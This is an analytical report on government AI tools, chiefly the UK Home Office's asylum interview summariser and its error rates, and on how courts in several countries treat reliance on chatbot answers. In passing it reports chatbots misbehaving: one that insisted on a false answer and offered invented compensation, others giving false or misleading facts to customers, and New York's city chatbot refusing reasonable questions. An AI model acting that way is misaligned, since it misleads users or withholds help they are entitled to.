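The Home Office's tool is used at an earlier stage, to summarise what an asylum seeker said at interview for the official who will write the decision. If the summary leaves out a fact, the official may leave it out too, and it will then be missing from the decision itself.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group say the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. If so, the tool's error rates do not show what the best current models could achieve. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the government's notes on conditions in other countries.

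The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summarising tool in 2024. Sixty officials used it in the first and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Officials who had summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

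Technical specialists read every summary before any official saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The time savings and the effects on decisions therefore come only from summaries that a specialist had approved. The evaluation does not account for the specialists' time.

Only 26 officials answered the survey after the first trial. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23%, about six people, were not fully confident in it. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each fact came from, so officials who wanted to verify a summary had to search the transcript. Some said they had saved very little time for this reason.

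The Home Office had weak evidence for its conclusion that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found similar proportions satisfactory, but did not publish the numbers. Even if they had checked all 429 logged cases, a difference of about ten percentage points between the groups could have been indistinguishable from chance.

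Existing decisions are also a low standard to match. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework June December 2025* that 54% of sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. About 6% of the decisions were probably wrong in outcome or had failed on matters such as safeguarding.

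Donald Campbell complained in *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, written for the legal campaign group Foxglove, that the government had briefed the media about saving "44 years of time" without mentioning the evaluation's less favourable findings.

### After the rollout

The Home Office gave the summarising tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. A week earlier, a minister answering a question in Parliament had cited the pilot's figure of 9% as the error rate, according to Parallel Parliament. The Home Office then checked a sample of summaries from live cases.

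In October, the Open Rights Group published the results in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Its six-month investigation with two members of Parliament, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, used freedom of information requests and the MPs' written questions to ministers. The group reported that the failure rate was higher than in the pilot, that the Home Office had checked only 0.3% of summaries between April and July, and that nobody told claimants about the tool.

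The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 22% at the first assessment. At a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed again, or 15% of the original sample.

Either rate, 15% or 22%, is higher than 9%, though the gap is less certain for 15%. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true figure could be about 10% to 20% for the lower rate and about 16% to 28% for the higher one. But the Home Office has not said how it chose the summaries, and the pilot's reviewers may have used a different standard.

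Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, describes the later standard using the Home Office's answers. The marking form has five criteria, but a summary can fail on only two of them. These are usefulness for getting to know the case and factual consistency, where a score of 2 or below means failure. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score does not fail the summary.

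Suppose a woman says at interview that police detained her twice, and the summary mentions only the first time. The summary could still pass review, because it is consistent with the transcript and an official would probably find it useful. An official who later reads about the second detention in her written statement may think she has added to her story, and her claim may depend on being believed. In the pilot, reviewers removed summaries with missing information. Under the later rules, a reviewer could fail this one only by deciding that the omission made it useless as an introduction to the case. The true rate of serious omissions may therefore be higher than the published failure rates.

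The estimate that the Home Office checked 0.3% of summaries is less reliable. It is based on about 70,000 cases over four months, calculated from an average of 17,515 a month. But the inspectors reported that only about 58,500 people were waiting for a first decision in October 2025, and fewer than 50,000 the next month. The monthly average probably includes cases that didn't need a new summary. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, the Home Office checked about 1% of them, which is still half the 2% of decisions it aims to sample routinely.

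A sample of 203 is large enough to give a rough failure rate, whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000. The more serious problem with checking so few is that almost every faulty summary reaches the official who decides the claim. In the pilot, a specialist reviewed the tool's summaries before they reached the official. If 15% fail, about 150 of every 1,000 unchecked summaries would be unfit for use.

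The Open Rights Group also doubts that the tool has made the system faster. Since April 2026, the monthly number of first decisions has fallen by about 42% compared with the same period in 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. This is weak evidence against the tool, because the asylum service was already losing about 42% of its decision-makers each year before the rollout, and a smaller backlog leaves fewer cases to decide. But the figures do show that saving 23 minutes on a transcript does not necessarily shorten waits.

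The policy search tool gets less scrutiny, although an error in it could affect many people from the same country at once. In its pilot, 79% of the officials who answered the survey were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and it saved an average of 37 minutes per case. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that the testing had stopped by August.

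### How ministers answered

Ministers defend the tool mainly by saying that it does not decide anything. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records a 28 April answer from Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, to an MP who had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that the tool was "an aid to case working" and that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He added that the department's quality checks cover whether officials considered every document. The tool had just gone live, and he said the arrangements for evaluating it and collecting feedback were still "being set out".

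If officials read everything, a faulty summary can mislead them only briefly. The pilot's 11 interviewees supported this defense, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and the main benefit the Home Office claims is that officials spend a third less time reviewing the transcript. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes a little too far, since a good overview can help someone read the full text faster, and some pilot users treated the summary as a refresher. It still seems unlikely that every official could read 50 pages as carefully in 49 minutes as in 72.

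Officials are also under pressure to work quickly. In the inspectors' July 2025 survey, 84% of the 252 decision-makers who responded said senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. The inspectors found that some officials had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office did not permit Copilot for this work. In these conditions, officials are unlikely to always follow a rule that they must read everything, and the monthly quality check does not compare the summary with the transcript.

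The Home Office relies on caseworkers to report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If even 10% of 20,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers reported fewer than one in 250 of them, because they either missed the errors or noticed them and did not write in.

Ministers rejected an independent audit, saying the tools were still at an early stage of deployment. That is a reason to postpone a final verdict but not an audit, because the tools already affect people's claims and errors are usually most common early on. The Home Office said the tools were missing from the government's public register of algorithms because development had begun before registration became mandatory, and that staff were completing the records retrospectively.

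### Who could notice the missing fact

In August 2026 Anna Turley, who had succeeded Norris, confirmed that asylum seekers are "not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claims. Claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary of it, so the person most likely to notice that a second detention is missing cannot point this out.

An English court used a better arrangement in one family case. The parties agreed to Judge Hesford's AI-simplified versions of the judgment. Their advocates knew the case and represented opposing interests, so either side would probably have objected to a sentence that subtly favoured the other. This review takes little extra work in a single case because the lawyers are already involved. It would be harder to arrange for every judgment, and it may miss conditions that matter only to people outside the case.

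The Home Office could borrow the principle by sending each claimant the summary along with the interview record. Many claimants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check it, and some have neither, so this could not replace checks by specialists. References to the transcript would help everyone who checks the summary, including officials, to verify what it contains. But only someone who gave the interview or has read all of it can find what is missing.

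## Can a person rely on what an official AI told them?

New York's restaurant owner could read the city chatbot's answer and act on it the same day, whereas asylum seekers never see the summaries that officials read about them. If she kept part of a waiter's tips and the waiter later claimed the money, she would almost certainly have to repay it, whatever the chatbot had told her. Courts in the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia disagree about when a public authority must stand by a wrong statement, but a chatbot's quick answer to a general question probably wouldn't bind the authority in any of these countries. At best, the answer might spare the restaurant owner a penalty.

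No court seems to have ruled yet on reliance on an official chatbot, although a small tribunal may have done so without anyone reporting it. Reliance means acting, or failing to act, because of what one was told. The law on reliance comes from cases about human officials, letters and leaflets, and judges would have to extend it to chatbots.

### Fairness against the law

The owner has a strong argument from fairness. The city invited her question, answered it under its own name and was far better placed to find the mistake. If both parties were private, a court might well apply estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has reasonably relied on.

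The argument against holding the state to an official's mistake is that legislatures make the law and officials only apply it. If such mistakes bound the state, an official could give away, by accident or as a favor, what the legislature had refused. Two restaurant owners on the same street would face different rules because the chatbot had given one of them a wrong answer.

Honoring a wrong answer also costs somebody money. When a tax office does it, the public loses a little revenue, but if a court honored the answer about tips, the waiter would lose wages because of a conversation he took no part in.

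Courts are much more willing to excuse a person from punishment than to let them keep something the law doesn't allow them to have. Almost everyone thinks it is unfair to fine someone for following official advice, and waiving a fine takes nothing from a third party.

### The United States: the farmer and the welder

In 1945 a group of Idaho farmers applied for federal insurance on 460 acres of spring wheat. They were reseeding 400 of those acres, where they had earlier planted winter wheat. The local committee that handled applications told them the whole crop was insurable, according to CaseBriefsCo's study summary, *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill*. Their application did not mention the reseeding, and the government's insurer accepted it. Drought then destroyed most of the crop. The insurer refused to pay because a regulation it had published excluded spring wheat reseeded on winter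 wheat land.

In *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the insurer by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that if Congress had written the exclusion into the statute itself, the ignorance of the farmers and of the insurer's agent would have been "immaterial". He held that a valid regulation has the same force, and that publication in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, gives notice to everyone, including people who have never opened it. The local committee therefore had no power to insure this wheat, and anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority.

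Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register. He agreed that people should turn "square corners" when they deal with the government, but saw no reason why the corners "should constitute a one-way street". His objection is stronger now that institutions offer official chatbots precisely because most people cannot find or follow the published rules.

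The U.S. Supreme Court gave a further reason in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. When he had the chance of extra work, he asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn. They told him the old rule, which Congress had changed, and gave him an out-of-date leaflet. He took the work, went over the new limit and lost six months of benefits, just under $4,000.

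Richmond asked the right people before he acted and got their answer in writing. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against him, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorised them, and Congress had not authorised this one. OPM, the agency that won the case, later relied on it in a dispute about annual leave, explaining that if officials' unauthorised statements could commit public money, the executive could spend against Congress's wishes.

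Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, also worried that if wrong advice cost the government money, agencies would give less advice, and people who could not afford a lawyer would suffer most. He feared endless litigation over real and imagined misinformation.

The worry about people claiming advice they never received is weaker for chatbots than for conversations at a counter, because an agency can easily disprove such claims if it keeps its logs. The worry about cost is stronger. A clerk with an old leaflet misleads a few people, while an official chatbot can give hundreds of inaccurate answers within weeks. An agency that had to honor all of those answers might well withdraw the chatbot.

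*Richmond* covers claims for public money and left open whether estoppel could apply in other cases, but in practice there is very little room for it. The Supreme Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed, and lower courts usually require "affirmative misconduct", meaning something worse than carelessness.

In an earlier decision, *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a healthcare provider could not rely on oral advice, partly because putting advice in writing makes its author reflect and lets others review it. A chatbot's answer is written, but nobody reflected on it or reviewed it. A judge who followed the Court's reasoning would therefore treat the answer more like oral advice.

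State courts are not much more generous. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), a developer built a 31-storey building under a permit that the city had granted by mistake. New York's highest court let the city revoke the part of the permit that broke the zoning rules, reasoning that a diligent developer could have discovered the error. The owner eventually had to remove the top 12 floors. Since even a developer with a city permit lost, a restaurant owner who relied on a chatbot's approval is unlikely to do better.

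#### Relief from penalties

American law is more lenient about penalties. Under section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, the tax service must cancel a penalty that results from its own wrong written advice, though the taxpayer still owes the tax. This applies only if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing, supplied adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the reply.

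A typed question to a chatbot looks like a specific written request, but the statute covers only advice from an officer or employee acting in an official capacity. Read literally, it protects someone who received the wrong advice in a letter but not someone who received it from a chatbot. A court might still treat the chatbot's words as the agency's own, as Philip Nickel's idea of proxy speech would suggest. An agency can also extend this protection without waiting for Congress, as the IRS showed in 2021 when it said it would consider reasonable reliance on its published questions and answers in deciding on certain penalties.

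Criminal cases have their own rule, which is that a state may not entrap citizens by punishing them for what its officials told them was allowed. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions for this reason.

### Britain: a promise, if it is clear enough

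In British public law, the principle of legitimate expectation can require an authority to keep its assurances. The best-known successful claim is *Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled residents a home for life, then decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because breaking it would have been an abuse of power.

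The principle has helped taxpayers as well. In October 2024 a British tax tribunal sided with a company called Treasures of Brazil. HMRC, the tax authority, had specifically told the company not to charge value added tax, then billed it for failing to do so. Manzini, in *Specific advice overrides guidelines*, concludes from the case that such advice protects a taxpayer even when it contradicts HMRC's published guidance, though decisions at this level do not bind other tribunals. The tribunal asked whether it was fair to collect the money, whereas an American court following *Richmond* would have asked whether Congress authorised the exemption.

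To get this protection, a person must meet several conditions, one of which is that the assurance was clear and unqualified. In a 2026 case, a claimant argued that the government had bound itself to consult before changing inheritance tax reliefs for farms and businesses. The High Court refused permission to proceed, finding the government's published documents on consultation too heavily qualified to create an expectation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Every official chatbot discussed so far that writes its own answers comes with some warning to check them, so an authority would certainly argue that the chatbot's assurance was qualified too.

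The person must also have disclosed all the relevant facts. According to Casemine, the claimant MPS lost a dispute over an HMRC ruling because its letter had not presented the facts fairly and fully. Devereux Chambers' *High Court hands down judgment in £10m VAT legitimate expectation case* describes HMRC making a similar argument against an airline recruitment company in a £10 million case about a 2009 clearance letter.

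This condition would defeat many people whom a chatbot had misled. For example, the pensioner in the tax charity's test asked GOV.UK Chat about his heating payment. If he also had rental income but didn't mention it, the chatbot's answer would be misleading, and HMRC could respond that he can't rely on it because he left that income out.

It is also unclear who gave the assurance. HMRC collects the tax, but the Government Digital Service built the chatbot, so HMRC could argue that it never gave the pensioner an assurance. However, a user of an app called GOV.UK can hardly be expected to know which department its answers come from.

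Even someone with a good claim may struggle to find the right court. In a dispute involving the supermarket chain Morrisons, a tax tribunal accepted that it could hear legitimate-expectation arguments only because it was bound by an earlier ruling, which it thought was wrong. *Headless chickens* (Prytherch and Chughtai, 2026) describes the cost and delay for taxpayers who have to bring parallel cases in the tribunal and the High Court. The question of jurisdiction came up again in the Upper Tribunal's *Queenscourt Limited v The Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs* (2026), a case about the tax on dip pots in takeaway meals. A pensioner with a small heating payment at stake cannot afford to argue over this the way a company can.

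### Germany: a promise in writing, or a repaired position

Under section 38 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an official's promise to issue, or not to issue, a particular official act, such as a permit or a fine, binds the authority only if the competent authority gave it in writing. The authority may be released if the facts or the law change so much that it would not have made the promise. Section 38 doesn't cover a clerk's explanation of the rules, because that is information and not a promise, and for the same reason it would not cover most of what chatbots produce. A chatbot's promise not to fine someone would probably fail the writing requirement, which in electronic dealings normally calls for a secure signature.

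German social law has a more generous remedy. Everyone has a right to advice about their benefits, and when a social authority gives wrong advice, courts can order the authority to put the person in the position that correct advice would have given them. The claimant must show that the authority breached its duty to advise and that this caused the loss, but does not have to show that any official was at fault.

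Suppose a German benefits office's chatbot tells a new mother that she can apply for parental allowance at any time, when the office backdates payments by only about three months. If she relies on that answer and applies after ten months, a court could treat her as having applied on time. No court has had to decide whether a chatbot's mistake breaches the duty to advise. It probably does, because the office would be using the chatbot to perform that duty. The duty can also be breached without fault, so it would not matter who was to blame for the error.

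The remedy is available only if the authority can repair the damage by a lawful act. It can treat a late application as timely, but it cannot treat an event in the claimant's life as if it had not happened. Charles Richmond might therefore have lost in Germany too, because he had earned the extra money. The German rule helps people who missed a procedural step because of wrong advice much more than it helps people who broke a condition of the benefit for the same reason.

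### The Netherlands: three questions

The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with public authorities, restated its approach in May 2019 in a case about building work on an Amsterdam roof. A court now asks three questions.

- Did someone make a statement, or act in a way, that reasonably gave the person the impression of a considered position on how the authority would use its power in their case?
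- Could the person reasonably think that the speaker expressed the view of the authority that held the power?
- If so, does the person's interest in having the promise kept outweigh the other interests, such as enforcing the law and protecting the neighbours?

An authority that goes back on its word for good reason may still have to compensate the person.

Previously, Dutch authorities could often avoid being held to a promise by showing that the official who made it had no power to do so. The second question is now judged from the citizen's side, which should help people who use official chatbots. An ordinary user could reasonably think that a chatbot on the city's website gives the city's view, and need not know which office runs it. The first question is harder for them, because a chatbot mostly explains general rules and seldom appears to take a position on one person's case. That question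 would become easier as chatbots come closer to giving the "personalised" answers promised for GOV.UK Chat.

Dutch tax disputes go to different courts with their own case law, and reliance can succeed there too. In 2024 a district court cancelled additional VAT assessments because the tax inspector's actions had given a company a reasonable expectation, according to VATupdate's *Principle of legitimate expectations stands in the way of additional VAT assessments* (2024). In the areas it covers, European Union law also protects legitimate expectations when an authority has given "precise assurances". A judge would take the viewpoint of a reasonably prudent trader, as VATupdate's *Good things to remember about the EU principles* (2020) explains from the court's decisions. A prudent trader who saw a notice about possible errors would probably check.

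### Australia: the letter that nobody decided to send

The closest case to an AI system speaking for an authority involved a much simpler computer system. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both of them, entered some details into a computer system for standard letters, and had a letter sent without reading it.

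The letter thanked Pintarich for promising to pay his account and said, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43". It described this "payout figure" as including interest. The sum was about A$318,000 less than the account showed. Pintarich took the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

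In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued before the Federal Court of Australia that the tax office had already decided the matter in 2014 and could not decide it again. All three judges agreed that the natural meaning of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Celantano had agreed to a date for payment, but he had not made up his mind about the interest, and wrongly thought he lacked the power to cancel so much. Since nobody had reached a conclusion, the majority found that the letter did not communicate a decision.

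Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought this idea of a decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and some statutes, such as the one on registering business names, treat a computer's decision as the agency's own. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He accepted that some official-looking papers have no legal effect, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher. But Celantano had the authority to decide and was doing his job, and nothing should have alerted Pintarich to the mistake.

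Kerr also pointed out that the bank had relied on the letter when it lent money. He doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, because so much of an agency's work now combines people and automated systems.

Kerr's argument is stronger, at least where a person has applied for a decision and receives what looks like one. Under the majority's test, an official who reads a letter, misunderstands the law and sends it has made a decision, but one who sends it unread has not, so an agency gains by not reading its own letters. The more of the work a language model does, the more often an agency could disown the result.

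Both sides accepted that the tax office could cancel interest only by making a decision, so the majority did not hold that official letters have no effect. The judges raised possible arguments from contract and estoppel but refused to let Pintarich add them so late, although Kerr thought they had potential merit. An estoppel argument would also have been difficult, since Australian courts, unlike British ones, do not enforce an expectation of a particular outcome.

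Most chatbot answers are not decisions under Kerr's test either, because the user has not applied for anything. The dissent would matter if an AI system wrote the letter at the end of a real application, because a misstatement in that letter could look exactly like a ruling in the applicant's favor.

### What the restaurant owner would get

Suppose each country had a tipping law like New York's, and a public authority's chatbot told the owner she could keep some of the tips, and she did.

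| Country | Why the "yes" would not protect her | What might still help her |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts almost never apply estoppel against a public body, and a city cannot change state labor law | Proof of good faith could spare her extra damages |
| Britain | A general answer with a warning is not a clear and unqualified assurance | Little, if the waiter brings the claim |
| Germany | The answer is not a written promise about a particular official act, and the social-law remedy does not cover wage disputes | She might escape a fine if she could not have avoided the mistake |
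| Netherlands | The answer explains a rule and does not appear to promise how an authority will treat her | She could argue that a fine would be unfair |
| Australia | Nobody made a decision, and courts do not enforce expectations of an outcome | A court could take her honest mistake into account in setting a penalty |

Even a perfect assurance would not fully protect the owner in any of these countries, because it would bind only the authority that gave it, and the tips belong to the waiter. New York City could agree not to pursue her, but it could not release her from the waiter's claim.

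In New York, an employer who withholds wages may owe the worker the same amount again as damages, unless she proves she had a good-faith basis for believing she was following the law. If she had kept $8,000 in tips, the chatbot's answer might save her from owing another $8,000 in damages. The worker's lawyer would reply that the city told the employer to check the link, and that the linked page did not answer her question. The employer would also need her own copy of the conversation, since the city did not plan to keep most conversations.

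Congress has occasionally protected employers who relied on official guidance, at their workers' expense. Under a 1947 law, employers who violated federal minimum wage or overtime rules can avoid liability if they relied in good faith on a written ruling or interpretation from the responsible federal office. The defense covers only that office's writings, so it does not extend to a city chatbot's answers. A legislature could extend it to official chatbots, but underpaid workers would then bear the cost of the chatbots' mistakes.

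### Guidance that simplifies and does not bind

In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky study how American federal agencies use chatbots and similar tools. They start from the point that agencies have to serve the public as well as enforce the law, and that serving the public includes helping people understand the law. Their research ran from 2019 through 2023, and from 2021 they worked under the auspices of the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. They reviewed the automated guidance of every federal agency and interviewed the technologists and lawyers behind it.

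They criticize what they call "simplexity", in which an agency presents complicated law as if it were simple without explaining that it has simplified it. A chatbot does this more thoroughly than a leaflet. Readers can see that a leaflet was written for everybody, but a chatbot answers the user's own question, addresses them as "you", and seems to have considered their circumstances. People then follow the answer, although the agency does not regard itself as bound by it.

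Wealthier people can pay for an answer they can usually rely on. A taxpayer can ask the American tax service for a private letter ruling, which the service will normally stand by, but the standard fee is tens of thousands of dollars. People with less money depend most on free guidance such as the chatbot's, but they have the weakest right to rely on it, and the agency may disown the answer.

The best reply is that guidance has to simplify to be useful. The simple answer is right for most people, because their circumstances and questions are ordinary, and without it many would guess or give up. Kennedy made a related argument in *Richmond*, that if every answer were binding, agencies would give fewer and more cautious ones. New York City's restrictions on its chatbot left it refusing reasonable questions, which suggests that he had a point.

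This reply is a good reason to publish simple guidance, but it doesn't justify penalizing the few people the guidance misleads. An agency could waive penalties for people who followed its chatbot in good faith and still collect whatever they owe. That would cost little, since most answers are right and the waiver wouldn't change the tax or benefit itself. It would also give the agency a reason to keep records of what its chatbot told people.

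*Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), the Administrative Conference of the United States' recommendation 2022-3, recognises that automated guidance saves staff time and can make answers more consistent, but warns that its "seemingly personalized nature" may lead users to rely on it unduly. It says agencies should consider whether good-faith reliance on a tool will count as a defense against penalties, and announce their position prominently. An agency that reserves the right to depart from what its tool tells people should announce that too. The Conference also wants users to be able to obtain a dated record of the conversation, which the restaurant owner would need.

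The recommendation leaves the main choice to the agencies. An agency complies fully if it considers a defense, rejects it and clearly announces that decision. The Conference can't compel agencies to do even this, and it is unclear how many have adopted a policy on reliance. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) returns to the subject in a wider recommendation on guidance that agencies give to individuals, which covers how far people can rely on what they are told. That suggests the question was still open two years later.

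A warning protects the user only if the user knows what to do about it. The restaurant owner who reads "You cannot rely on this answer" still doesn't know which answer she can rely on. An agency could do better by giving users a way to get an answer the agency will stand behind, such as a button that sends the question and the chatbot's answer to an official who confirms or corrects it in writing. It could limit this to answers that would cost the user money if wrong.

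### When the wrong answer came from a private chatbot

Inland Fireworks, a firm in Parkes, New South Wales, could not blame a public institution for the wrong information it relied on, because the information came from ChatGPT. The state's workplace safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, had issued notices seizing A$80,000 worth of the firm's imported fireworks. The firm asked ChatGPT how to apply to the state's Industrial Relations Commission for a review, and ChatGPT gave it a wrong email address. The firm sent its application to that address the day before the deadline and received no notice that the message had failed.

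Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to treat Inland Fireworks' application as valid or to allow more time, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents that summarises a news report of the ruling. He called the case a "fairly straightforward demonstration of the risk" of relying on a chatbot without checking. The firm stands to lose the fireworks and pay more than A$100,000 to have them destroyed.

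The result is harsh but understandable, because no public body had told the firm anything false. There was no official statement to enforce, and the correct address was available from the commission. Australian tribunals have been unsympathetic to applicants who rely on ChatGPT to prepare their claims. In a 2025 dismissal case, the applicant needed extra time and had used ChatGPT to prepare his claim. Fair Work Commission Deputy President Slevin found that the claim did not address what the law required him to prove, as the law firm Swaab recounts in *Artificial intelligence folly called out by Fair Work Commission*. A tribunal considers the merits of a claim when it decides whether to allow more time, so the weak draft counted against him.

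Inland Fireworks would have had a much better argument if SafeWork's own chatbot had supplied the address, because the company would have lost its chance to challenge the seizure by following an answer from the body that seized its goods. Germany has a rule for a similar situation. An official decision there normally comes with a notice explaining where and by when to challenge it, and if the notice is missing or wrong, the person generally has a year instead of a month. A chatbot's answer is not part of that notice, but a German court can excuse a late filing when the person was not at fault, and a wrong address from the authority itself would be a strong excuse.

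People probably have the best chance of relying on an official chatbot's answer when its mistake is about procedure. If a court accepts a firm's late application, the firm gets a hearing and may still lose the case. Nobody loses money that is legally theirs, as a waiter would if a court let a restaurant owner keep the tips.

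## Who pays when the answer causes a loss?

A court can easily extend a missed deadline, but a person who has spent money because of a chatbot's answer needs somebody to repay it. Private companies have begun to lose such cases. For public institutions, the only guide is the law on wrong advice from human officials, which varies widely between countries. The US government almost never pays, while British, Canadian and German authorities sometimes do.

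### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, then applied for the refund. Air Canada refused because a page on the same website, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

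Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Rivers found one in the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer.
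- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
- The defendant was negligent in making it. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is right and another wrong.
- The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

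Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this argument "remarkable" and said it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Commentators often attribute those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's paraphrase. Rivers held that a chatbot is just a part of the company's website.

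Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The tribunal seems to have made two small mistakes in adding up the fares, and on its own figures the damages should have been C$20 higher.

The case is famous, but as a small-claims decision it does not bind other courts. Soon after it came out, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "low-level" and its analysis superficial on a mailing list (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them. On the same list, Low wondered whether such terms would have held up against a consumer. They might have, so an airline that produced its terms might have won.

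A German appeal court has since reached a similar result with fuller reasoning. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a beauty clinic whose two directors present themselves as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked, the clinic's chatbot had said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither is. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association that sued, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that a contractor had built it and trained it only on the clinic's own accurate texts.

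The judges held that the clinic used the chatbot as a technical means of talking to patients and had enough control over it. They relied on the fact that, after the complaint, the clinic had the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", and the false answers stopped. Almost any institution that corrects its chatbot after a complaint would give a court the same evidence.

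The clinic must stop making the claims and pay €260 in costs. The judgment was not final in June 2026, and the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), DLA Piper takes the Canadian and German cases together as a sign that judges will treat chatbots' statements like any other text on a company's website.

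### A promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese user named Liang had less success against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot maintained that its answer was correct, stated that Liang would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

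The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court announced the judgment on 29 December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a case note by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, but the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026.

Liang first argued that the developer had promised to pay. Under Chinese law only people and organisations can make binding declarations, so the chatbot could not have promised anything itself. The court then considered whether the promise was the developer's, and found that the chatbot was not the developer's agent or messenger and that nobody had programmed it to offer compensation. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf. The court added that users cannot reasonably treat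 the output of such systems as a company's commitment, because the systems are known to be unpredictable.

Liang also claimed damages for the false information itself. The judges applied liability for fault rather than strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defective product even if it was careful. They regarded generative AI as a service without fixed, testable standards of quality, and feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. The developer therefore had to take reasonable care but not guarantee correct answers. It had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and beside the conversation, and had used the industry's usual measures against errors. The court also found that Liang had suffered no actual loss.

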